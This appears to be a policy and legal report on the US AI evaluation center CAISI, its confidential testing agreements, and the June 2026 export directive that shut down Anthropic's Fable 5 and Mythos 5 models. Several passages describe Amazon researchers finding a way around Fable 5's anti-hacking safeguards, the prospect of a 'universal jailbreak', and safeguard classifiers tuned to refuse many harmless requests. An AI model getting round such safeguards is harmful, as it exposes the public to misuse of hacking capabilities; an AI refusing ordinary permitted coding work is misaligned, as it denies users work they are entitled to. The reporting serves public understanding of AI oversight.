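### What CAISI publishes

By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since the first agreements. Some of them were on advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST did not break the total down by company or say how many evaluations took place before release.

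The model assessments that CAISI published in 2026 are of Chinese systems, judging by NIST's list of CAISI news. CAISI can often test these systems without an agreement because several Chinese developers publish their models' weights. It ran one of these models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on cloud servers in April and reported the results in CAISI (2026). The evaluation used nine benchmarks (standardized tests) in hacking, software engineering, natural science, mathematics and abstract reasoning.

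To combine the results, CAISI used a statistical method from school examinations that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. A model of ability θ has a 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))) chance of solving a task of difficulty δ. CAISI converted the abilities to a scale on which 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek's model scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would succeed more than 90 percent of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time.

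CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's model was about eight months behind the American frontier. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose had put it level with models released only two months earlier. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, and two of them were not public, so DeepSeek had less opportunity to prepare for them. CAISI did not publish a similar check of the American companies' claims.

In June 2026, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while the administration carried out a new executive order on AI, according to unnamed sources cited by The Wall Street Journal (Gizmodo, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). But in July, CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai (NIST, 2026). Six days later it published another, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026),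 on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

The Kimi K3 assessment found that the model was far behind the most capable models at hacking. One test gave the models 41 known weaknesses in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never turned one into full control of the target, whereas the most capable models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, though nobody was defending the network.

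Testers still need the agreements with American companies even when they test Chinese models. In the Kimi comparison, they ran the closed American models with safeguards disabled, which ordinary customers can't do.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that the center had stopped publishing its research and that Congress had begun asking why in August. This seems inconsistent with the July assessments unless the pause mainly affected reports on American models or took full effect later. The center has not stopped publishing altogether. In early December, NIST's news page carried an invitation to comment by February 22, 2027, on draft guidance about measuring "uplift," or how much an AI model improves what a person can do. The public can therefore comment on some of the center's methods but knows little about how American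 models perform under them.

### What the agreements require

Jackson (2024) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the 2024 memorandums are not legally binding. Either company could withhold a model without breaking the law, and the institute had no legal duty to test what it received. NIST calls the 2026 arrangements simply "agreements." It describes CAISI's agreements with developers as voluntary, but has not explained whether any part, such as a promise of confidentiality, is enforceable.

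Most of what the public knows about the terms comes from NIST's two announcements and the companies' own accounts. The announcements describe the agreements' general purpose, the access to models before and after release and, for 2026, the provision for classified testing. They do not specify how early a company must provide a model, how long testers may keep it, who may see the results or how a company can leave the agreement. Since the agreements are voluntary, a company could presumably stop providing models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in May 2026 the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the three new agreements without explanation.

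CAISI cannot delay a release. A developer could release a model despite an alarming report from CAISI without breaking any rule that CAISI enforces. Neither announcement mentions an approval step, and NIST calls the improvements that companies make after a test "voluntary product improvements."

A developer deciding whether to take part in testing now has to consider how BIS might respond to either choice. Given Kessler's account of CAISI's role in the Anthropic case, a company that gives CAISI an unprotected model may be giving officials evidence for an export restriction. Refusing also carries risks, because Kessler has warned developers who do not come forward.

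CAISI uses a different legal form for some research partners. It has a cooperative research and development agreement, which allows the government and a company to do research together, with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models. They announced the agreement in February 2025, and the first benchmark came out 20 months later. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the benchmark, which Scale built on a subject the government chose. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models and found that they usually answered even when they recognized that a question might be dangerous.

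### Money, staff and independence

CAISI receives $10 million a year, according to ABC News, or about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. Renting enough chips for a single training run of 10^26 operations could cost 14 times CAISI's annual budget, at the prices assumed for the reporting proposal.

ABC News calls the center "tiny" and reports that staff have left. NIST's page on the center gives no staff numbers, but its $10 million budget sets a rough limit. If each employee cost $250,000 a year in pay, benefits and overhead, the budget would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The center can borrow experts from other agencies and use tests that outsiders build, but it still has to divide a small team among five developers, a growing number of Chinese models and its work on standards.

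The center has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took the job. Transformer reports that some people attributed this to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The center still had no permanent director in November.

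No statute establishes CAISI, so an administration can rename, redirect or close it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) covers a bill that would establish the center in law and authorize its funding. The bill was still at the committee stage that June.

Two former government officials told the Associated Press that officials at the center had been asked in autumn 2026 to report informally to a White House office. Critics worried that political appointees might soften or suppress findings to suit the industry. Others thought the connection might bring the center more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, since being close to the President may draw more attention to the center's findings but also make unwelcome ones harder to publish.

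### The dispute over confidential testing

The main arguments for confidential cooperation are speed and access. The government did not need a new law to begin testing, and it obtained unprotected models and internal documents that a company would hesitate to hand over if they might become public. It could also report a flaw before criminals learned of it. OpenAI's one-day repair is good evidence that this can work. Some of the companies want a stronger center, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

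The companies' accounts are limited evidence because OpenAI and Anthropic each chose which examples to publish, and most of the examples end with the company fixing the problem. They show that government testers can find serious flaws, but not how often a company disagreed with the testers or released a model before fixing the flaws they had found. There have been more than 40 evaluations but few public reports, so outsiders have no good way to find out.

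Transformer argues that America's system for vetting its own models has little influence over what happens to them. This may be too harsh about security flaws, which companies have their own reasons to fix. The criticism is more convincing when a finding would be expensive to act on, such as a dangerous capability that calls for a delayed release. CAISI can then only try to persuade the developer, and while its findings stay secret, it can't count on customers or Congress to add pressure.

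Officials have a reasonable argument for withholding some results, because an attacker could learn from a detailed report which model to use or which safeguard to attack. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, accepted this concern in a letter to two White House officials about the reported pause (Budd, 2026). He wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together, and he asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible." He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

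The o1 report suggests that a compromise is possible. After OpenAI had seen the initial findings, the two institutes published their methods, scores and doubts without including instructions for an attack. Newer models are far better at hacking, so officials might now have to leave out more detail. They could still publish which models CAISI tested, whether it tested them before release, and whether the developers fixed the problems it found.

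## The June 2026 export directive to Anthropic

American and British government testers helped look for weaknesses in Claude Fable 5 before Anthropic released it on June 9, 2026. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an is-informed letter imposing a license requirement on Fable 5 and a sister model, Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut off both that night. Lutnick relaxed the requirement in a second letter on June 26 and withdrew it in a third on June 30.

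### The release and Amazon's warning

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave it only to a few organizations in Project Glasswing, its program for defensive security work. Fable 5 was the version for everyone else. Its safeguards included classifiers that block hacking requests, which Anthropic set to refuse many harmless requests as well so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

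It is unclear whether the government approved the release. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said that the company had told officials the planned release date several times and that they did not object. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company who said that the government had approved the release. Both accounts come from Anthropic's side, and no law required approval.

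Officials were already worried about who could use Mythos. Anthropic had first offered it in April to 12 American technology and financial companies, and then, in consultation with security agencies, to about 40 more software companies. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration later approved a list of 111 organizations, many of them abroad, and that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Officials then considered export controls but held off when Anthropic cut off the company's access, according to *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026). The National Security Agency was reportedly still pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out.

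On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon had already notified Anthropic, in which it has invested at least $13 billion. Two sources told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy first brought up the problem on a scheduled White House call about something else. But *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an unnamed source told Politico the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Jassy also told Bessent he was concerned about the hacking abilities of every frontier model. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

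### The ultimatum and the June 12 letter

An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" without giving further details. An official said the administration had already spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the latest model. White House adviser David Sacks wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, that he refused, and that the administration then reluctantly imposed the controls.

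The government and Anthropic agree that officials made a request before issuing the directive, but disagree about how much time and information Anthropic had. The company already knew what Amazon had found, but it says the government gave it only verbal evidence and never identified its specific concern.

Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) treats the 90 minutes as the time Anthropic had to comply with the letter. In Axios' timeline, the deadline was part of an earlier, informal demand. Anthropic faced no legal requirement until the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., more than four hours after the call.

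Lutnick's letter to Amodei required Anthropic to apply for a license before exporting either model to any destination or releasing it to any foreign person, wherever that person was. The requirement would last until BIS sent another letter changing or rescinding it. The letter explained how to apply and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for failing to comply.

The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was section 744.22, the rule on foreign military intelligence. The other was a provision of ECRA that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before.

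Lutnick gave almost no facts to support either ground. He cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, but as the Harvard Law Review essay notes, he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Nor did he explain why a risk from a few countries required a license for Canadian or Japanese users. Lawyers soon questioned whether the department had the authority to issue the directive.

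The letter did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans in the United States. But Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m., while Anthropic's other models stayed available.

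Practical reasons are enough to explain a complete shutdown. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, and each release to a foreign person without a license could have been a separate violation. The shutdown may also have served a political purpose, as Reddie (2026) remarks in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*.

### The dispute over the risk

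Anthropic argued that the weakness was minor. It tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. On June 14, over 80 people from the cybersecurity industry, including senior figures at Nvidia and Adobe, backed the company in an open letter to Lutnick, according to Reuters.

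Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities. One told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they had not reached Mythos's level, and that any model that did would have to go through the administration. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic's "lack of seriousness" and said officials would not have acted if the company had fixed the problem or paused access.

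Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass, but it could not establish what evidence the officials had. Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access in their conversations.

The public evidence supports Anthropic's account of what this particular bypass let people do, though much of that evidence comes from the company or from an expert to whom it showed the report. The government published no evidence to the contrary. But officials may have been more worried about the next bypass. Anthropic had said that someone would probably find a "universal jailbreak" eventually, meaning a technique that gets past a model's safeguards across a wide range of forbidden tasks. Because the safeguards restricted access to Mythos-level hacking skills, even a small early failure could reasonably count as a warning. However, the same danger existed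 when Anthropic gave notice of the launch, and the company says nobody in government objected then.

The warning concerned Fable 5, but Lutnick's letter also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and was available only to selected partners. The earlier dispute over the South Korean company may explain why officials included Mythos 5, but the letter gave no reason.

### The talks and the June 26 letter

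Amodei spoke with Bessent and other senior officials on the day of the letter and reportedly spent the weekend trying to get the decision reversed. Anthropic's technical staff then took over much of the work, meeting officials almost every day, first online and then in Washington, including at the Commerce Department on June 15. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts consider impossible. By June 16 the Washington talks had ended without an agreement, but two days later Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal.

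Lutnick's second letter, on June 26, allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a license to organizations listed in an annex. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that these were more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies. The letter also covered foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic.

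Lutnick wrote that the talks had made "significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were in place. He did not say what had changed, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. He also reserved the right to change the list at any time.

The letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5. As a result, Anthropic still needed a license to give its foreign engineers access to Fable 5, even though they could now use the model with fewer safeguards.

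| User | License needed from June 12 | License needed from June 26 | License needed from June 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizens and permanent residents in the United States | Neither model | Neither model | Neither model |
| Anthropic's foreign employees | Both models | Fable 5 | Neither model |
| Foreign employees of listed organizations | Both models | Fable 5 | Neither model |
| All other foreign persons | Both models | Both models | Neither model |

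Lutnick addressed this letter and the next one to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer. Spencer Fane takes this as a sign that the two sides had bypassed Amodei in their negotiations. Amodei had clashed with the administration over military use of Anthropic's models, but Sacks denied that the export controls had anything to do with that dispute.

### The withdrawal and Anthropic's promises

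On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. In his letter, he based the decision on BIS's new evaluation of "diversion risks" (the chance that the models would reach forbidden users) and on Anthropic's commitments to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day.

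The main technical change was a new classifier, which Anthropic trained to block the behavior in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier stops the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, which falls short of the unbreakable safeguards that officials had reportedly demanded. It also flags more of users' harmless coding and debugging requests, which then go to an older model, Opus 4.8.

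CAISI tested both the original safeguards and the new ones. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong," but the public has only the company's account of this verdict. If it applies to the original safeguards too, the department's own testers thought highly of the protections in place when Lutnick imposed the controls. That would make the lack of an explanation harder to excuse, though he could still have been right, since strong safeguards may be too weak for a model this capable.

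Anthropic also said it would give the government expanded early access to future models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with Anthropic staff available to help the testers. The company promised to notify officials quickly of serious jailbreaks, show them its threat reports before publication, and set aside computing power for joint research. It said it would also work toward a voluntary security standard for all frontier developers.

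Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Its proposal scores each jailbreak on four measures: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the June weakness would score low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same things. An agreed scale might have given both sides a more definite basis for their arguments on June 12.

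Some of these promises extended what Anthropic already did, since it had given government testers early access to models for nearly two years. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the license requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments." Spencer Fane points out that the letter set no criteria for doing so and provided for no notice, hearing or appeal.

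Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) quotes Lutnick as saying publicly that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5." The word "approve" is odd because the department has no statutory power to license a model's domestic release, and the President's June 2 executive order had disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models. One person familiar with the June 12 letter had already described the result to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime."

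### The cost to customers, workers and allies

Customers lost Fable 5 without warning. One of them, the legal technology company Legion LegalTech, sued the government. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) quotes Legion's complaint that each day of the directive disrupted its product and sidelined its engineers. Legion had an interest in stressing the damage, but many other businesses that had built the model into their products probably had the same difficulty. Spencer Fane observes that the shutdown was too long for the credits that contracts usually offer after a brief outage, and perhaps too short to justify ending a contract.

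Many of Anthropic's employees were born abroad and needed its models for their work. The directive covered those who counted as foreign persons, even in the company's American offices. They waited two weeks for Mythos 5 and longer for Fable 5. The company also had much to lose, as it had recently raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and was preparing to go public.

The directive treated citizens of allied countries the same way as those of China or Russia. British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. The European Commission said the controls "should not be discriminatory," according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The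 first relaxation did little for allied governments because the organizations on the June 26 list were American. After the withdrawal, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the US government on which other Glasswing partners, at home and abroad, would get Mythos 5.

Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said the directive could also discourage developers from being open with the government about their models. Anthropic had worked with official testers before the launch and still lost the model three days after it, so other developers might well wonder whether cooperating would help them. Officials said Anthropic lost the model because it refused to act on the warning.

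### Questions from Congress and Kessler's testimony

On June 18, House members Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu, two Democrats and two Republicans, sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what evidence the department had of a military-intelligence risk, who had done the technical evaluations, and whether officials had tested rival models against the same standard. They also asked when the government first raised its concerns, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide when to restore access. They wanted answers by June 26 and offered to hold a classified discussion if necessary.

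BIS Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler faced some of the same questions at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing on July 14. His prepared statement, Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, covered fines, chip smuggling, tariffs and connected cars, but not the Anthropic letter, which committee members raised.

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington, asked about the report that Jassy's warning had led to the controls. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had contacted the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said of the decision, according to S&P Global. He said the government based it on its own evaluation of what could go wrong if the model spread.

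Lutnick's letter went out the day after Jassy spoke to Bessent, which left little time for a new technical assessment. However, officials had been considering export controls for weeks, so they may already have had an evaluation and treated Amazon's warning as the last piece of evidence. Outsiders cannot tell whether this happened without the evaluation or at least its date.

Kessler also testified that the decision did not go through the interagency review that license applications receive, and did not have to. But other parts of the government were closely involved. According to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers use Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), Bessent was leading the administration's response to Mythos, and the Wall Street Journal reported that President Trump signed off on the decision. Treasury helped use a power that Congress gave to Commerce, as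 it did with the later rule on remote access to chips.

He answered only part of what the four House members had asked. They had also asked about the second authority in the letter, for emerging technology, which they read as requiring an interagency process and public notice before the department could control a model under it.

Jayapal said the case raised concerns about ad hoc enforcement. Gregory Meeks of New York, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration was increasingly making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of open rules that apply to everyone. Ami Bera, a California Democrat, praised Anthropic's cooperation, then asked the question that prompted Kessler's warning about BIS's tools.

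On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic wrote that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts," and that the directive did not meet that standard. Its tone was warmer after the settlement, but it still called for strong regulation that would apply equally to all frontier developers.

When Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement, Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security." But he also described the controls on Anthropic as a step toward objective standards for reviewing frontier models (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*). Asked whether the administration would set public rules for the whole industry, he said,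 "I think that's going to happen."

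## Whether the export directive was lawful

ECRA lets Commerce impose a license requirement on a single company by letter, as Lutnick did on June 12. But lawyers dispute whether Anthropic was exporting anything when it answered foreign users' prompts, and whether either provision Lutnick cited could cover every foreign person. The department has said little publicly about its legal reasoning, so the best arguments on its side come mostly from outside lawyers and the wording of the law.

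Suppose a Canadian engineer in Toronto, who works for a California software company, asks Fable 5 to find a bug in a program that drafts contracts. The directive can apply to her only if some part of her exchange with the model's American data center is an export.

### Whether a model is technology

ECRA defines technology to include information "necessary for the development, production, or use of an item" (U.S. Code, *Title 50—War and National Defense*, 2021). Information therefore counts as technology because it helps people make or use something else, as blueprints help an engineer build a turbine.

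Model weights fit that definition fairly well, since nobody can run the model without them. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) calls them the cleanest fit for export control, and BIS had treated them as technology in the AI Diffusion Rule. But Lutnick's letter required a license for the two models and did not single out their weights. According to Mayer Brown, this was the first time the department had treated a model itself as controlled technology, but Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that Commerce had already regulated model exports under President Biden. Mayer Brown and McGuire seem to disagree only about whether a model is more than its weights.

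The department's best argument is that the letter used "model" as an everyday word for the weights, which are an item whether they are technology or software. The EAR's definition of technology contains the word "models," although Mayer Brown notes that the word dates to at least 1996, long before anyone had this kind of model in mind.

If the model is just its weights, however, a control on it applies only to people who receive the weights, which the Toronto engineer never does. Rozenshtein points out that such a control would mainly affect Anthropic's own foreign researchers, including some of the people best placed to repair the safeguards. To restrict customers, the department has to treat either the running service as the item or use of the service as an export. Mayer Brown adds that if the model is technology, the letter should have identified what the model is needed to develop, produce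 or use, but it did not.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines exports to include both "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States" and deemed exports, which are releases to foreign persons inside the country. Lutnick's letter invoked both categories. The engineer in Toronto falls under the first, and she would fall under the second if she moved to San Francisco on a work visa.

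When a user in Toronto queries the model, only its answer leaves the United States. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* describes the export rules as built around separate transfers of an identifiable item, which makes them awkward to apply to a service that anyone can use at any time.

The department could reply that a model's danger comes from its use. A foreign spy who wants to break into a power company gains about as much from renting Mythos 5 as from owning a copy. The statute may allow this argument, because Congress wrote that an export "includes" transmissions and releases, which may not be a complete list. BIS's own regulation is narrower because it defines what export "means" by listing specific transactions, and an agency that wants a broader definition would normally amend the regulation first.

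In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, cited by Mayer Brown, BIS had also told companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Companies had relied on those opinions, which were still on the BIS website when the agency wrote to Anthropic. An advisory opinion is weaker than a regulation, and an agency can change its position, but BIS gave no sign that it had done so before it threatened penalties. In its November rule on remote access to chips, BIS again avoided calling the rental of computing power an export, which is hard to reconcile with the June letter.

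When an engineer in San Francisco uses Fable 5, the question is whether Anthropic has "released" anything to her. In a 2016 rule quoted by the Harvard Law Review essay, BIS explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and neither is "potential access," because neither reveals the underlying technology. SLAC's *Deemed Export*, guidance from a national laboratory in California, gives typical examples of releases, such as reading plans that reveal controlled technology or discussing it with a colleague. An engineer who chats with Fable 5 about a bug learns almost nothing about the model's weights or design.

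The essay also draws on the distinction between source code, which programmers write and people can read, and object code, which computers run and people mostly can't read. BIS does not treat giving object code to a foreign person in the United States as a deemed export, although a patient expert can reconstruct source code from it. The argument against finding a deemed export should be stronger when a customer receives neither the code nor the weights.

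That comparison helps Anthropic in San Francisco but not in Toronto, because BIS wrote the object-code exclusion only into the deemed-export part. A company that emails object code to Canada is still transmitting software out of the country. For the engineer in Toronto, Anthropic would have to rely on the simpler argument that it sent her no part of the model in any form.

Anthropic could also invoke section 734.7, which the essay describes as exempting widely disseminated software. This defense looks weaker because Anthropic would have to argue both that it had spread the model widely and that no customer had ever received it.

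### The argument from distillation

The department has a better argument than "use is enough," based on distillation, in which a developer sends a model enormous numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If enough answers can reproduce a model's abilities, giving access to the model might amount to releasing it in small pieces.

Anthropic has supplied some of the evidence that a model's answers carry its technology. It has warned repeatedly that foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, use distillation to copy its models' abilities. According to thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, it also formally accused the Chinese company Alibaba of a distillation campaign through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. Because Anthropic describes distillation as theft of its technology, it can't easily argue that its models' answers contain none of that technology.

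The Harvard Law Review essay replies that BIS has never treated the bare possibility of extraction as a release, and object code is the obvious precedent. Scale also matters, because an answer of 1,000 tokens fills about four kilobytes, while the weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at two bytes each, fill two terabytes, or 500 million times as much. Distillers need far fewer than 500 million answers because they produce a model that behaves like the original but has different weights.

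Preventing distillation would be a reasonable basis for restricting accounts that behave like those alleged to be Alibaba's, but it is a much weaker reason to require a license for a single question from Toronto.

### Single answers as technology

Rozenshtein suggests a way to avoid the problem of release. If a model's answer contains information necessary to develop or use something the EAR covers, such as software for cyberattacks, the answer itself may be technology. Working instructions for breaking into a hospital's network could qualify. The developer clearly transmits the answer to the user, so nobody has to decide whether access to the model is an export.

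The engineer's bug fix might also fit, because Congress's definition of an item includes all software, not just weapons. The EAR covers a great deal of ordinary technology that companies can export without a license, and BIS requires one only when it is concerned about the item, the buyer or the use. So the word "technology" alone can't separate dangerous answers from harmless ones.

The Harvard Law Review essay objects that Lutnick's letter did not mention the model's individual answers or name any controlled item they might help someone build. It adds that answers the model has not yet written are at most potential access. Rozenshtein doubts that his own theory justifies the whole directive. He called the legal framework "facially plausible" but thought a ban on all foreign use would need a preventive justification, namely that Anthropic's safeguards let too many dangerous answers through.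 Officials and Anthropic disagreed about whether they did.

| Theory of the export | The engineer in Toronto | The same engineer in San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | No export, because the weights stay on Anthropic's servers | No release, unless she works for Anthropic and can open them |
| Use of the model | Not an export under the advisory opinions | Probably not a release under the 2016 rule |
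| Distillation | Her one answer copies almost nothing | Her one answer copies almost nothing |
| The answer itself | An export only if the answer is technology | A release only if the answer is technology |

### Military intelligence and a worldwide rule

Even if Anthropic was exporting, Lutnick needed a provision that allowed him to require a license. One of the two he cited, section 744.22, applies to military intelligence in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Venezuela and a few other countries, but not Canada.

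The department has one good argument for going further, because the text lets the Bureau of Industry and Security act against these countries' military-intelligence organizations "wherever located." A Russian officer could open an account from Toronto under a false name, and Anthropic admitted that it could not check users' nationality in real time. If it couldn't tell such an officer from other users, a license requirement for everyone abroad may have looked like the only reliable barrier. Mayer Brown accepts that the risk had a factual basis in the public record, given the models' reported hacking abilities.

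But BIS can require a license under this section only for "specific exports." The most natural reading is that BIS must identify particular transactions, or at least a class of risky ones, as it did when it wrote to Nvidia about certain products going to China, an example from HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). The department could argue that it named two specific models, but an order that treats a request from anywhere in the world as a risky export leaves the word "specific" with little meaning.

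Other parts of the section also suggest that its drafters had narrower cases in mind. Outside the listed countries, it covers only 13 named organizations, such as Russia's GRU and the intelligence arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. License applicants must tell BIS everything they know about the military-intelligence use or user. Anthropic would have had nothing to report about the engineer in Toronto, yet BIS would have reviewed the application under a presumption of denial.

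The section also doesn't fit some of the dangers that officials described. It defines a military-intelligence use as work on certain military equipment, such as developing, operating or repairing items on the US Munitions List, so breaking into a bank may not qualify. BIS can avoid that difficulty by acting on the user's identity alone, but only if the user is a military-intelligence organization. That excludes criminal gangs, which would have found the bypass that Amazon discovered just as useful, and other government intelligence agencies, which come under a different section.

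ECRA's statement of policy supports both sides. Congress told officials to use export controls only after full consideration of the economic impact and "only to the extent necessary," and to tailor national security controls to technologies that pose a serious threat. It also wanted a system flexible enough for new threats and listed disruption of critical infrastructure among the dangers to prevent. A judge could not rely much on goals this general, but they make the directive's breadth harder to defend. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the directive even cut off Britain's AI Security Institute while it was testing the models.

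Section 744.22 could probably have authorized a letter covering users in the listed countries, perhaps with identity checks elsewhere, if serving those users counted as an export. Mayer Brown says there is no precedent for a requirement that covers every foreign person regardless of country or use.

### Interim controls on emerging technology

The other provision, section 4817, covers emerging and foundational technologies. It has no list of countries, so it could in principle support a worldwide rule, but the order of steps Congress set makes that difficult.

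Subsection (a), as printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, requires the President to run a regular process, involving several departments, to identify emerging technologies essential to national security. Officials must consider how foreign countries are developing the technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would stop it from spreading. The process must also "include a notice and comment period."

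Subsection (b) requires the Secretary to control technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)." He may use interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export." This describes an is-informed letter almost exactly, which is presumably why Lutnick cited it. But on the plain text, the letter comes after the Secretary identifies a technology and before he publishes a full regulation.

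The department could argue that an interim power is of little use if officials must wait for public comments before using it. Section 4817 describes the identification process as ongoing, and a developer can release a previously secret model worldwide in a day. The department might also claim that an earlier round had identified advanced AI in general, so it did not need a new round for each model.

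To accept the first of these arguments, a court would have to ignore a word that Congress chose. "Interim" makes sense with that word left in, since months or years can pass between identification and a final rule. The second argument depends on whether an earlier process covered models like these, and the department would have to point to that process. Kessler's statement that the letter needed no interagency review, reported by S&P Global, does not help the department. That may be true of is-informed letters generally, but section 4817 has its own process.

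ECRA's exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act does not solve the problem either, because this duty to take comments is part of ECRA itself.

Congress also told the Secretary to consider, when setting the level of control, which countries already face export restrictions and who might use the technology. Lutnick set the same requirement for Canadians and Russians, which suggests that he gave those factors little weight. This looks like the weaker of the letter's two grounds unless the department can produce the missing identification.

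### What the Remote Access Security Act implies

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it when BIS issued its November rule. The bill would amend ECRA to let BIS regulate a foreign person's remote use of items under its jurisdiction. Rozenshtein takes the House vote as a sign that existing law did not cover foreign use of American software over the internet. Mayer Brown similarly infers that legislators think BIS needs more authority than it has. In his letter, Lutnick seems to assume that BIS already has that authority.

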